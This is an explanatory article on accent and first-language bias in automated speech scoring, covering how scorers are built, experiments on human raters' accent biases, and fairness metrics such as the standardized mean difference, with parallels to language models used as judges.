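# Accent and first-language bias in automated speech scoring, and what it teaches about language models used as judges

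## How machines score speech and how language models judge answers

In automated speech scoring, a candidate answers questions into a microphone and software produces the score that a trained examiner would otherwise give. Universities, governments and employers rely on English tests that use it when they admit students, grant visas or hire. *Developing an Automatic Pronunciation Scorer* (Cai, Naismith and colleagues, 2025) describes four such systems: SpeechRater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses for the speaking section of the TOEFL iBT; the Ordinate system behind the Pearson Test of English; CASE, which marks Cambridge's Linguaskill test; and the Duo Speaking Grader of the Duolingo English Test.

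The people who take these tests grew up with many different first languages, and most of them keep some of the sounds and rhythms of that language when they speak English. Test researchers have therefore worked for years on whether machines give the same score to two people who speak English equally well but with different accents. Since 2023, a related question has come up for developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. They now often have one model grade another's answers, and they need to know whether two equally good answers get the same grade.

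### From a recording to a score

Loukina and Yoon explain that most speech scorers compute a set of measurements from a recording and its transcript, then combine them into one number. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019) worked with a scorer of this kind at ETS and documented its parts in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*. Each test-taker in their data answered six questions, speaking freely for 45 seconds or a minute on each. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software transcribed the answers. It had been trained on 800 hours of English speech from 8,700 non-native speakers with more than 100 first languages.

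The program then used the audio and the transcript to calculate 77 features for every answer. A feature is a number that captures one property of the speech. Fluency features come mostly from timing. They include how often and where the speaker pauses, how many syllables the speaker says per second, and how often the speaker restarts or repeats a phrase. The usual method for pronunciation computes how well the audio at a given moment fits a reference model of the sound that the transcript calls for. According to Cai and colleagues, SpeechRater has five measures of this kind, and more for stress, intonation and rhythm. Grammar and vocabulary features come from the words of the transcript. Content features compare those words with the question or with earlier good answers to it. Chen, Zechner and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Scoring of Nonnative Speech Using the SpeechRater v. 5.0 Engine*,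 list content features among the additions to SpeechRater in the decade after its first use in 2006, but Loukina and colleagues left them out of their version.

If the speech recognizer gets a word wrong, the pronunciation features compare the audio with the wrong sounds, and the vocabulary and grammar features describe a sentence the speaker didn't say.

The next step turns 77 numbers into one. Human raters had already given each answer a score from 1 to 4, and Loukina and colleagues fitted a linear regression to those scores:

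$$S = b_0 + b_1 f_1 + b_2 f_2 + \dots + b_{77} f_{77}$$

Here $S$ is the machine's score, each $f$ is a feature and each $b$ is a weight. The fitting procedure finds the weights that bring $S$ as close as possible to the human scores over 19,942 training answers. The variant used here, ridge regression, also keeps the weights small, which helps when many features overlap. This step uses no theory of good English, so if raters tend to give higher scores to faster speakers, speech rate will tend to get a positive weight, whether or not the raters were right.

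On 6,768 answers from people not included in the fitting, the machine's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.71. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no tendency to rise and fall together. The correlations for single features ranged from 0.05 to 0.63, all lower than for the combination.

A working test also needs a filter and a way to combine scores. *A three-stage approach to the automated scoring of spontaneous spoken responses* (Higgins, Xi and colleagues, 2011) describes both in the early years of SpeechRater. Before scoring, a filter set aside answers that the program could not score. Afterward, an aggregation model combined a candidate's scores on several questions into a total.

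### Scorers that take audio or text directly

Many newer scorers drop the hand-made features. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, trained one neural network on raw audio and another on transcripts. The first started from wav2vec 2.0, a model that had already learned general patterns of speech, and the second from ModernBERT, which had learned general patterns of text. Training adjusted the networks' weights until their output followed the human scores.

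Hand-made features have trouble capturing higher-order qualities, such as whether an answer is coherent as a whole. A network that receives the whole answer could in principle capture these, but nobody chose what it measures, and it may learn to rely on something easy, such as length. Gao and colleagues checked for this on recordings from Speak & Improve, an online practice platform for learners of English. They used rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists and ignores the size of the gaps between values. The examiners' scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the number of words in the answer, since better speakers do tend to say more. For the text network's scores, the correlation was 0.87. The audio network's scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with speaking time, compared with 0.45 for the examiners' scores.

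Gao and colleagues call this a shortcut, and a learner could exploit it by simply talking for longer. Their remedy adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$L = -\rho(\text{machine}, \text{human}) + \lambda\,\rho(\text{machine}, \text{word count})$$

where $\rho$ is rank correlation and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training minimises $L$. At a $\lambda$ of about 0.13 the text network's dependence on word count fell to the examiners' level and its accuracy stayed competitive; beyond that, accuracy dropped more sharply. The method only works for a property that someone has thought of and can compute. Word count is an easy case. Accent is a much harder one.

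Some recent systems mix the approaches. Phan, Lähteenmäki and colleagues (2026), in *CASA*, join part of the speech recogniser Whisper to a small language model, which also receives the transcript, the scoring rubric and only three hand-made fluency measures: duration, share of silence and words per second. The system's scores correlate with human scores at 0.83, and about 85% fall within half a point of the human score on a scale from 2 to 5.5. The language model can also check content. When Phan and colleagues replaced the real questions with one about nuclear reactors, it flagged 99.9% of the answers as off-topic.

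The old features still carry a lot of information, though. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, combined speech-timing features with a single fluency judgement by a language model that received only text. On 130 learners' speeches, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the consensus of about 80 trained raters, compared with 0.76 for timing alone and 0.73 for the median individual rater.

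### What a score should measure

To decide whether a score is biased, we must first say what ability or quality it should measure, which test researchers call the construct. Loukina and colleagues define a fair test as one where differences in scores come only from differences in skills that belong to the construct. Measuring fairness is a separate problem, since several reasonable measures of it can disagree.

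In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick named two ways a test can mismeasure its construct. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow and leaves out something important. The 77-feature scorer is an example. The human raters' rubric covered content but the scorer's features did not, so a fluent, grammatical answer to a different question could have scored well.

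A test can also be too broad, so that scores vary with something the test isn't meant to measure. Messick called this construct-irrelevant variance, and Cai and colleagues, who all work for Duolingo, found a case in their own data. Among people with the same human rating for pronunciation, every automatic scorer they tried gave lower scores to those who recorded on Windows computers than to those who used Macs. The Windows recordings were slightly noisier. The gap was largest for the company's new scorer. Windows users had lower ratings on average in its training data, and Cai and colleagues think it had learned to associate poor audio with poor pronunciation.

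Irrelevant influences can raise or lower a score. A bad microphone can make a speaking test harder, and a question that the candidate happens to have rehearsed can make it easier. However, what counts as irrelevant is often open to dispute. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably an irrelevant influence on scores in a test of mathematical knowledge but part of the wider ability that some mathematics teachers want to assess. Accent raises the same kind of dispute in a speaking test.

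### Accent, intelligibility and comprehensibility

People who talk of a "strong accent" tend to conflate accent, intelligibility and comprehensibility. Accent, strictly, is how far a person's pronunciation differs from that of a reference group of speakers. Intelligibility is how much of what the person says a listener understands, and comprehensibility is how easily the listener understands it. A listener may understand every word from someone who differs audibly from a Londoner in nearly every vowel. Listeners may also have to work hard to understand a speaker, even if they catch every word.

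Some pronunciation differences make speech harder to understand than others. English has many pairs of words that differ only in *l* and *n*, such as *light* and *night*, and far fewer that differ only in *th* and *f*. Linguists say the first contrast has a higher functional load. Munro and Derwing tested the idea in 2006. Cai and colleagues report that listeners in that study found speakers who substituted certain high-load consonants less comprehensible than speakers who made low-load substitutions.

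A speaking test can measure pronunciation without measuring accent as such. If a listener cannot tell which word the speaker meant, communication has failed, and the score should reflect that. The Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), a widely used scale of language ability from A1 to C2, includes intelligibility in its descriptions of pronunciation. But a test need not penalize departures from British or American norms that make speech no harder to understand. Cai and colleagues describe a shift in the field from the native speaker as the standard towards intelligible speech, though they note that researchers have yet to agree on which features define good pronunciation in a second language.

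The distinction between accent and intelligibility is hard to build into software. A typical pronunciation feature measures distance from a reference, which is nearly the definition of accent. The Duo Speaking Grader uses the recogniser's confidence in its transcript, which Cai and colleagues treat as a stand-in for intelligibility. But this measures only how intelligible the speech is to that recogniser. If its training recordings contained little of some accent, its confidence may be low on words that any human listener would understand.

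Training data made a measurable difference to the new scorer that Cai and colleagues built, which was exploratory and not part of the live test. The scorer compares each sound with patterns learned from diverse speakers, then pools the results over words and whole utterances. They trained it on speech from people with many first languages, which experts had rated for intelligibility, individual sounds and prosody (stress, rhythm and intonation) together. It reached a rank correlation of 0.82 with the experts, who agreed with each other at 0.86. The same design reached 0.71 when trained on a public set of short read-aloud recordings by Mandarin speakers, rated under a different scheme.

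### Reliability and its blind spot

Human raters disagree with one another, and this limits how well any machine can match them. Reliability is the name for consistency: Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe it as the extent to which scores agree over repetitions of a measurement. In the classical theory, an observed score $X$ is the sum of a true score $T$, the average a person would get over endless repetitions, and a random error $E$. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores:

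$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2(T)}{\sigma^2(X)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ stands for variance. Under the theory's assumptions it also equals the correlation between two parallel measurements, for instance two equally good raters scoring the same answers.

This explains why the machine in the ETS data correlated with the human scores at 0.71, while two human raters correlated with each other at only 0.66. A second rater's score contains fresh random error, and a regression on 77 features contains less of it, so the machine's higher correlation does not make it a better judge of English than the raters. By the same theory, if 0.66 is the reliability of one human score, even a machine that reproduced every true score exactly would correlate with that human score at only about 0.81, the square root of 0.66. The ETS machine's 0.71 was some way below that maximum.

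Reliability cannot detect an accent bias that all raters share. If every rater takes half a point off for a certain accent, they will agree with each other as well as before. Lee and Harris note that systematic bias can reduce validity without affecting reliability, and that if it enters the reliability calculation at all, it counts as true variation and raises the result. A machine fitted to those raters' scores would reproduce the deduction and still correlate very highly with them.

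### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Its prompt contains the task and the answer to grade, and often a rubric or a reference answer. In direct scoring, the judge gives one answer a number or label, such as 7 out of 10. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Direct scores let a developer compare thousands of answers, provided the judge uses the scale consistently. Pairwise comparison doesn't need a consistent scale, but a win is only weak evidence of quality unless the other answer was good.

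*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) traces the name "LLM-as-a-judge" to 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues. They found that leading models such as GPT-4 matched human judgements in English more than 80% of the time. They also noticed that judges can favour an answer because of its length or position, or because the same model wrote it. The practice has spread quickly since then, and a keyword search for the survey found 650 papers that mention LLM judges in the main archive of computational linguistics, up to November 2025.

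Developers use judges in benchmarks for open-ended work, such as summarising a document or following an instruction, where there is no single right answer. They also use judges in training, for example to pick the better of two answers, so that the new model learns to produce answers like that one more often. A judge's bias distorts benchmark rankings, and when the judge is used in training, the bias can end up in the new model's behaviour.

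Automated speech scorers and LLM judges are both trained on human judgements and used in place of human judges, and people defend both uses by pointing to the models' agreement with humans. A speech scorer, however, learns from examiners' scores on the kind of task it will mark. An LLM judge has often had no training on the task, and the human judgements behind it are more diffuse, consisting of the text it learned from and the ratings people gave its answers during training. Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of model on the same speaking test. Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model with no training on the test, matched the examiners' ranking about as well as the fitted text network did, with a correlation of 0.76 for each. It also relied less on word count (0.73, against 0.87 for the network and 0.66 for the examiners), which Gao and colleagues attribute to its never having had the chance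 to learn that shortcut from the test's own data.

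## How accent affects the human raters whose scores machines learn from

If human raters mark some accents down for reasons unrelated to how well the speaker communicates, a speech scorer trained on their scores learns from a faulty standard. Comparing average scores can't show whether raters do this, because speakers with different first languages may also differ in grammar, fluency and vocabulary. Experimenters have avoided this problem by keeping the recording the same and changing what listeners believe about the speaker.

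### The same voice with a different face

Rubin (1992), in *Nonlanguage factors affecting undergraduates' judgments*, played American undergraduates a short lecture recorded by a native speaker of standard American English. As they listened, some students saw a photograph of a white instructor and others saw a photograph of an East Asian instructor. *Reverse Linguistic Stereotyping* (Kang and Rubin, 2009) reports that students in experiments of this kind heard more of a foreign accent when they believed the speaker was Chinese, although there was none. They also understood less, typically by about 12%. However, *Social Expectation Improves Speech Perception in Noise* (McGowan, 2015) points out that the difference in comprehension in the 1992 experiment was not statistically significant.

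Kang and Rubin call this reverse linguistic stereotyping, in which listeners' beliefs about a speaker change what they report about the speech. In ordinary linguistic stereotyping, listeners hear an accent and draw conclusions about the speaker.

Their own experiment measured how prone individual listeners are to do this. They played 158 people, 102 of them native English speakers, two parts of a lecture on galaxies, both spoken by the same man from Michigan. One part came with a photograph of a white teaching assistant and the other with a photograph of an Asian one, in varying order. Between the two, everyone heard a speaker with a real East Asian accent. Kang and Rubin then took each listener's ratings of superiority and social attractiveness, and subtracted those for the supposedly Chinese speaker from those for the supposedly American one. A larger difference meant a stronger tendency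 to stereotype.

When listeners believed the speaker was Chinese, these two differences explained 9% to 12% of the variance in their comprehension and in their ratings of his teaching and accent. When they believed he was American, the differences predicted none of the three.

The percentages are probably too high, since the F statistics that Kang and Rubin print beside them correspond to only about 4% or 5%. The measure is also partly circular, because a listener who disliked the "Chinese" lecture for any reason would get a high stereotyping score and would also tend to rate the teaching badly. The comprehension results are less open to this objection, because listeners had to fill in 52 words missing from a transcript. On that test, the difference in social attractiveness was a significant but modest predictor (standardised coefficient −0.18), and the difference in superiority was not significant.

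Kang and Rubin chose people who had never rated speech for a standardised test. Language teachers are closer to real examiners, and *Testing the malleability of teachers' judgments of second language speech* describes an experiment on 28 teachers of German in western Canada. Half heard critical comments about undergraduates' German just before they rated recordings of adult learners. Native German-speaking teachers who heard the comments gave lower marks for accent, comprehensibility and the accuracy of vowels and consonants, but not for intonation or flow. Non-native teachers who heard them gave favourable marks on all five measures. Each group had only about seven teachers, so a few individuals could have produced much of this pattern.

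Some experiments have found no effect. In *Language and Nonlanguage Factors Affecting Nonnative Undergraduate Students' Reaction to Itas*, Lima showed 55 international students a video of a lecture and varied what they learned about the speaker's nationality. This information did not affect how they rated the lecture or the speaker.

### Prejudice or mismatch

Rubin's explanation was that prejudiced listeners expect a foreign speaker to be hard to understand, so they don't try as hard. But people may also use what they know about a speaker to prepare for the sounds they will hear. A listener who sees a Chinese face may expect Chinese-accented English, and then have trouble understanding a Michigan accent because the voice doesn't match the face.

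Both explanations predict what Rubin found, because his speaker always had an American accent. They make different predictions for a speaker with a Chinese accent. If the cause is prejudice, listeners should still do worse with a Chinese face than with a white one, but if the cause is mismatch, they should do better.

McGowan tested this with sentences read by a native Mandarin speaker and mixed with the babble of other voices. Listeners typed what they heard while looking at a Chinese face, a white face or a plain silhouette. They were about 7 percentage points more accurate with the Chinese face than with the white one, the opposite of what the prejudice account predicts. Accuracy with the silhouette fell in between and did not differ significantly from accuracy with the Chinese face. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the matching face improved accuracy or the mismatching face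 reduced it.

A mismatch between face and accent cannot fully explain why a speaker's face affects how well listeners understand them. *Does race impact speech perception?* (Kutlu, Tiv and colleagues, 2022) paired American, British and Indian English with white and South Asian faces, and tested 25 students in Gainesville, Florida, and 25 in Montreal. In Gainesville, students transcribed all three varieties less accurately when they saw a South Asian face, even for Indian English, where the face and the voice matched. In Montreal, the face had no effect on transcription.

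Ritsema, Workye and Weatherhead (2024), in *Language Experience Influences Sociolinguistic Development*, ran a larger version of McGowan's experiment with 280 listeners, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of about the size McGowan had found. They found no such effect. English monolinguals got 64.4% of the words right with an East Asian face and 63.6% with a white one, and English–Norwegian bilinguals got 62.5% and 62.6%. The face didn't change ratings of accent strength either. One possible reason for the different result is that McGowan had told listeners the speaker would be a native speaker of either Mandarin or American English, while Ritsema and colleagues told them nothing about the speaker's language. Among bilinguals who saw the East Asian face, those with warmer attitudes to non-native speakers transcribed more accurately, which hints at prejudice in that group.

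Beliefs about a speaker can change how people rate an accent, an effect called reverse linguistic stereotyping, but its size and even its direction depend heavily on the experimental set-up. *Do faces speak volumes?* lists experiments in which the effect of the speaker's face disappeared or reversed, depending on factors such as background noise, the use of video instead of still pictures, and whether the same listeners saw both faces. *Social judgement of L2 accented speech stereotyping and its influential factors* therefore goes too far when it describes reverse linguistic stereotyping as confirmed by 25 years of studies.

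Listeners may also hear the same sounds but choose a different number on the scale. Psychologists consider this very different from a change in hearing, but both affect a machine that learns from the scores in the same way.

A rater who scores test recordings usually sees no photograph, but the accent can suggest where the speaker comes from. Experimenters can pair any face with any voice in the laboratory, but in a real test the accent and the beliefs it triggers always occur together, so we cannot tell from the scores alone which of them the rater responded to.

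### Familiar accents and shared languages

In a 1995 experiment, Munro and Derwing tested the difference between accent and intelligibility. Native English listeners wrote down what Mandarin speakers said and separately rated how strong their accents were. The listeners wrote down every word of some speech correctly, even though they rated it as heavily accented. A rater who lowers a score because the accent is strong may therefore be penalising someone whom listeners understand completely.

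Listeners also differ in how well they understand accented speech. In the experiment by Ritsema and colleagues, people who could identify a Mandarin accent in a separate recording had transcribed 67% of the words correctly, against 61% for everyone else. McGowan's more experienced listeners also did better, whichever face they saw. Both studies compared different people, so some of the gap may come from better general listening skills rather than familiarity with the accent.

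If familiar accents are easier to understand, raters who know a candidate's first language might give higher scores. Winke, Gass and Myford (2013) tested this on answers from the TOEFL speaking test. They found that raters who had learned Spanish were more lenient towards Spanish speakers, and raters who had learned Chinese towards Chinese speakers, according to Ishikawa (2023) in *Effects of Raters' L1, Assessment Experience, and Teaching Experience on their Assessment*.

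Other studies that Ishikawa reviews had mixed results. In a 2017 study by Lee, Korean students rated the accents and comprehensibility of other Korean students more harshly than foreign students did. Wei and Llosa found in 2015 that American and Indian raters were about equally severe on Indian candidates.

Even where leniency is real, which rater is mistaken depends on which listeners the test is supposed to represent. A rater who has studied Chinese may understand a Chinese candidate better than the candidate's future classmates will, while a rater who has never heard the accent may understand less than those classmates soon would.

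Raters' backgrounds usually affect their ratings less than how the speaker talks. In *Impact of rater characteristics and prosodic features of speaker accentedness*, Kang (2012) had 70 undergraduates rate 11 international teaching assistants and used software to measure the speakers' speech rate, pausing, stress and intonation. According to Ishikawa, those measurements explained 18% to 19% of the variance in the ratings. The raters' teaching experience and native-speaker status explained 7% to 9%.

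Bogorevich, in *Cognitive Processes of Native and Nonnative Teachers as Raters*, found no difference in overall severity between five American and five Russian teachers of English. All ten used the TOEFL rubric to score the same 12 recordings, by speakers of Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Their comments suggest that they were still thinking about accent. Some Russian teachers said their "ears were tired" from trying to follow unfamiliar accents, and one admitted to being harsh on Asian speakers because of their pronunciation. With so few raters and recordings, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Groups that are equally severe overall can also still be biased, because generosity to some speakers can offset harshness to others.

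Ishikawa's own data show how this can happen. They come from the International Corpus Network of Asian Learners of English (ICNALE), a collection of learners' speech and writing. Sixty raters scored 90 seconds of role-play by each of 60 students, 20 each from China, Japan and Thailand, out of 200. The F statistics imply that the raters' first language explained only 0.3% to 0.7% of the variance in scores for each nationality of student, and Ishikawa found no consistent difference between native or near-native raters and the rest.

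Yet the averages vary quite a lot. This table gives them for four of the five groups of raters, leaving out the fifth, which combined speakers of other languages.

| Raters' first language | Chinese students | Japanese students | Thai students |
|---|---|---|---|
| English or Filipino (17 raters) | 110.8 | 87.8 | 92.7 |
| Chinese (10) | 120.3 | 74.1 | 88.6 |
| Japanese (9) | 117.3 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
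| Thai (5) | 118.8 | 83.4 | 97.8 |

The Thai and Chinese raters both gave their highest marks, relative to other raters, to students who shared their language, although Ishikawa writes that only the Thai raters did. The Chinese raters put the Chinese students 46 points ahead of the Japanese students, while the English and Filipino raters, who heard the same recordings, put them only 23 points ahead. An effect that explains less than 1% of the variance among individual scores can still double the gap between two groups.

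Ishikawa's analysis treated the 3,600 scores as independent although only 60 raters gave them, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are. With only five Thai raters, one or two unusual ones could also have shifted the group's average considerably.

### What training and monitoring can remove

Training teaches raters to use a scale in the same way. In a 2018 study by Huang and colleagues that Ishikawa reviews, the scores of two teachers who had taken a training course correlated at 0.89. Training can also address accent directly. Xi and Mollaun reported in 2009 that Indian raters scored both Indian and other candidates more accurately after a regular training session, and that an extra session on Indian speakers made their scores for those speakers more consistent. But among 164 English teachers whom Noh and Matore studied in 2022, training had no significant effect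 on scoring. Ishikawa's raters all had to pass a test on a detailed scoring guide before they started, and their scores still showed the pattern in the table.

Kang and Rubin suggest using their two-photograph procedure to screen people who want to become raters. But they had not checked whether a person would get a similar result on another day.

Testing organisations can also monitor raters statistically. Bogorevich used a common method, many-facet Rasch measurement, which estimates the speaker's ability and the rater's severity together:

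$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \alpha - \delta - \tau_k$$

The left side compares the chance of a score of $k$ with the chance of the score just below it. On the right, $\theta$ is the speaker's ability, $\alpha$ is the rater's severity, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the criterion, such as delivery or language use, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of that step on the scale. When several raters have scored the same speakers, analysts can use the model to separate a rater's severity from a speaker's ability and correct for the severity. They can also add a term for each combination of rater and first language to check whether a rater is unusually hard on, for example, Korean speakers.

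"Unusually" here means in comparison with the other raters. If every rater takes the same amount off for a Korean accent, no rater stands out, so the model estimates a lower $\theta$ for all the Korean speakers and detects no rater bias.

### How a shared bias reaches the machine

*Bias and stereotyping human and artificial intelligence* discusses using AI to reduce listeners' bias, but warns that AI systems may have accent biases too. AI could help because a machine that receives only audio isn't influenced by a speaker's face and doesn't get tired. However, a machine fitted to human scores can learn an accent penalty that the raters share. How much of that penalty reaches a particular speaker depends on what the features reveal about accent.

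To see how, suppose the human score $H$ has three parts:

$$H = T + bG + E$$

$T$ is the score the speaker deserves. $G$ is 1 for speakers with a certain accent and 0 for everyone else, $b$ is the amount that raters wrongly add or subtract for that accent, and $E$ is random error. Training by least squares, as in the ETS scorer, pushes a machine towards the average human score for speakers with the same features $f$. If the random errors average out to zero, that is

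$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid f] = \mathbb{E}[T \mid f] + b\,P(G=1 \mid f)$$

The last term is the bias multiplied by the probability, given the features, that the speaker has the accent. When the features clearly reveal the accent, that probability is close to 1 for speakers who have it and the machine applies nearly the whole penalty to them, but when the features reveal nothing about accent, the machine spreads a small penalty evenly over everyone. Pronunciation features that measure distance from reference speakers reveal much about accent, and raw audio may reveal more, although Kwako found that removing the audio from a scoring model did not reduce the gaps between first-language groups.

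The machine smooths out differences between raters. If one rater is generous to Spanish speakers and another is not, the machine learns something like their average. A candidate's score no longer depends on which rater they get, but any bias that remains in the average applies to every candidate with that accent.

Agreement statistics do not reveal such a bias, and they can even be higher for a machine that reproduces it. Suppose that deserved scores have a standard deviation of 1, and that half the candidates, who are as able as the rest, have an accent for which every rater subtracts 0.4. Suppose also that random error is large enough for two raters to correlate at 0.66, as they did in the ETS data. A machine that reproduced the deserved scores perfectly would correlate with one rater's scores at 0.80. A machine that also reproduced the penalty would reach 0.81, so a developer who chose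 between them by agreement would choose the unfair one.

Comparing the groups' average scores would not reveal the penalty if the human scores were still the standard. The fair machine would score the accented speakers 0.4 higher than the raters did, so it would appear biased in their favour. The developer would need a measure of ability that does not include the penalty, such as how many of a speaker's words ordinary listeners can write down correctly, though this covers only part of what a speaking test is meant to measure.

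## What counts as a fair score across six first languages

Even if human raters had no accent bias and their scores could be treated as correct, a developer would still have to choose how to compare the machine's scores with theirs for each group of speakers. Sensible comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Loukina and colleagues showed this with the ETS data described earlier. They built artificial scorers that were fair or unfair by design and checked whether the usual measures distinguished them.

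### Six groups of speakers and four artificial scorers

In data from a live test, first language is mixed up with other influences. Some languages have far more speakers in the training data than others, and testing companies sometimes use different versions of a test in different countries for security. To avoid both problems, Loukina and colleagues drew equal samples of 742 people for each of six first languages: Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. About half of each sample had taken one version of the test and half another. The 4,452 people gave 26,710 answers. Three quarters of the people were used for training and the other 1,128, or 188 per language, for testing.

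The groups were equal in size, but their scores differed. On the scale from 1 to 4, German speakers averaged 3.35 and Japanese speakers 2.29. Raters gave the top score to 41% of the German speakers' answers and only 2% of the Japanese speakers'. People around the world have very unequal chances to learn English, so a gap like this isn't in itself evidence of bias. Loukina and colleagues therefore did not require a fair scorer to give every group the same distribution of scores.

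Each artificial scorer was a linear regression fitted to the human scores, and the four differed only in their input. The random scorer used a random number, so its scores had no correlation with the human scores. The near-perfect scorer used the human score plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and its correlation was 0.97. The noisier scorer used the human score plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which lowered the correlation to 0.83. The metadata scorer used only the candidate's native country and the country where they took the test. Its correlation was still 0.44, because average scores differ so much between countries.

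The first three scorers don't use first language, although the random one is useless for other reasons. A good check for language bias should therefore pass these three and fail the metadata scorer, which doesn't use speech.

### The standard check and why it can mislead

Testing companies mostly use the standardized mean difference (SMD). Here it compares the average machine score of a group with its average human score, after putting both on a common scale:

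$$\text{SMD}_g = \frac{\bar M_g - \bar M}{\sigma_M} - \frac{\bar H_g - \bar H}{\sigma_H}$$

$\bar M_g$ and $\bar H_g$ are the average machine and human scores of group $g$. $\bar M$ and $\bar H$ are the averages over all candidates, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation over all candidates. A positive SMD means the group does better under machine scoring than under human scoring, relative to the other candidates.

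In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed a framework for evaluating automated scores that is still widely used. Under this framework, any group with an SMD above 0.1 or below −0.1 needs a closer look. The looser limit for all candidates together is 0.15, as Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) lists the framework's other checks on groups, which are whether machine scores are equally closely associated with human scores in each group, equally reliable, and equally good at predicting a second rating or an outside measure. Researchers typically report only the SMD, according to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024). Liu, Qi and Lu still used it in 2025 to compare groups of essay writers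 scored by a language model, according to *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026).

The metadata scorer fails this check for all six languages, as it should. Its SMD is +0.93 for German speakers and −0.70 for Japanese speakers. But the noisier scorer also fails, with SMDs of −0.13 for German speakers and +0.11 for Japanese speakers, even though its only input was the human score plus random noise.

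This happens because least-squares regression minimizes expected error. A very high input value is probably partly noise, so the regression predicts a score closer to the average. Answers that raters had scored 4 therefore lost 0.29 standard deviations on average, and answers they had scored 1 gained 0.35. German speakers had many 4s, so their average score fell.

A short derivation gives the size of the loss. Write $z_H$ and $z_M$ for the human and machine scores in standard deviations from their averages. If the two correlate at $r$ and the noise has nothing to do with first language, then

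$$z_M = r\,z_H + u$$

where $u$ averages zero in every group. Taking averages within a group and subtracting the human average gives

$$\text{SMD}_g \approx (r - 1)\,\bar z_{H,g}$$

The SMD thus depends only on the scorer's accuracy and on how far the group's average human score is from everyone else's. The published proportions of 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s imply an overall mean of about 2.75 and a standard deviation of 0.75. The German average is 0.79 standard deviations above that mean, so the formula predicts (0.83 − 1) × 0.79, or −0.13. It works about as well for the other groups:

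| First language | Mean human score | In standard deviations from the overall mean | SMD from the formula | SMD reported for the noisier scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.35 | +0.79 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Spanish | 2.92 | +0.22 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Arabic | 2.74 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Korean | 2.63 | −0.17 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Chinese | 2.60 | −0.21 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Japanese | 2.29 | −0.62 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

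For the random scorer, where $r$ is zero, the formula predicts −0.79 for German speakers, and Loukina and colleagues report −0.78.

German speakers would lose points if a testing company used the noisier scorer. Before standardizing, the regression multiplies a group's distance from the overall mean by $r^2$, about 0.69 here, and the German average falls from 3.35 to 3.16. The SMD shows only part of this loss because dividing by the machine's smaller standard deviation spreads the scores out again. Some German speakers could miss a university's cut-off that they would have passed with human scores. But Loukina and colleagues point out that looking for the cause in how the scorer handles German speakers' answers would be a waste of time. The remedy is to make the scorer more accurate for everyone, especially at the ends of the scale.

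They confirmed the explanation with 2,700 answers, 450 per language, chosen so that every group had the same mix of human scores. On these answers, the SMDs of the first three scorers all shrank to less than 0.02, while the metadata scorer's stayed high.

### Three measures of the machine's errors

Loukina and colleagues then used three measures instead of one. If $S$ is the machine's score for an answer and $H$ is the human score, the machine's error is $S - H$. Each measure is the share of variance that first language explains ($R^2$), so 0 means it explains none and higher values are less fair.

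*Overall score accuracy* is the share of the variance in the squared error, $(S-H)^2$, that first language explains. It is high when the machine's errors are larger for some groups than for others, whether its scores are too high or too low.

*Overall score difference* is the share of the variance in $S-H$ itself that first language explains. It is high when the machine's scores are too high on average for some groups and too low for others. It is much like the SMD, but it isn't standardized.

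*Conditional score difference* is the extra share that first language explains once the human score is already in the regression:

$$R^2(S-H \text{ on } H \text{ and first language}) - R^2(S-H \text{ on } H)$$

This measure is high when people with the same human score get different machine scores depending on their first language. Test researchers make similar comparisons for individual test questions and features.

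The three measures were applied to the artificial scorers and to three real ones. The first real scorer, the baseline, was the 77-feature engine. The second had a separate regression for each first language, fitted only to answers from speakers of that language. The third used only the 34 features that differed least between first-language groups at the same human score. In this table, a dash means first language had no significant effect at the 1% level.

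| Scorer | Correlation with human scores | Overall accuracy | Overall difference | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.020 | 0.189 | – |
| Near-perfect | 0.97 | – | 0.012 | – |
| Noisier | 0.83 | 0.003 | 0.058 | – |
| Metadata only | 0.44 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.207 |
| Baseline engine | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.062 |
| One model per language | 0.72 | 0.003 | – | 0.135 |
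| 34 features | 0.67 | 0.004 | 0.045 | 0.030 |

The metadata scorer is fairer than the near-perfect one when fairness is measured by overall difference. It gives people roughly the average score for their country, so its errors nearly cancel out within each group, even though it can give a fluent speaker and a beginner from the same country the same score. Only the conditional difference sorts the four artificial scorers correctly.

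### Why a scorer cannot be fair in every sense

Berk and colleagues, who studied algorithms that predict reoffending, showed that several definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once except in trivial cases. Loukina and colleagues conclude that the same may be true of automated scoring when the machine does not agree perfectly with the raters and the groups have different score distributions.

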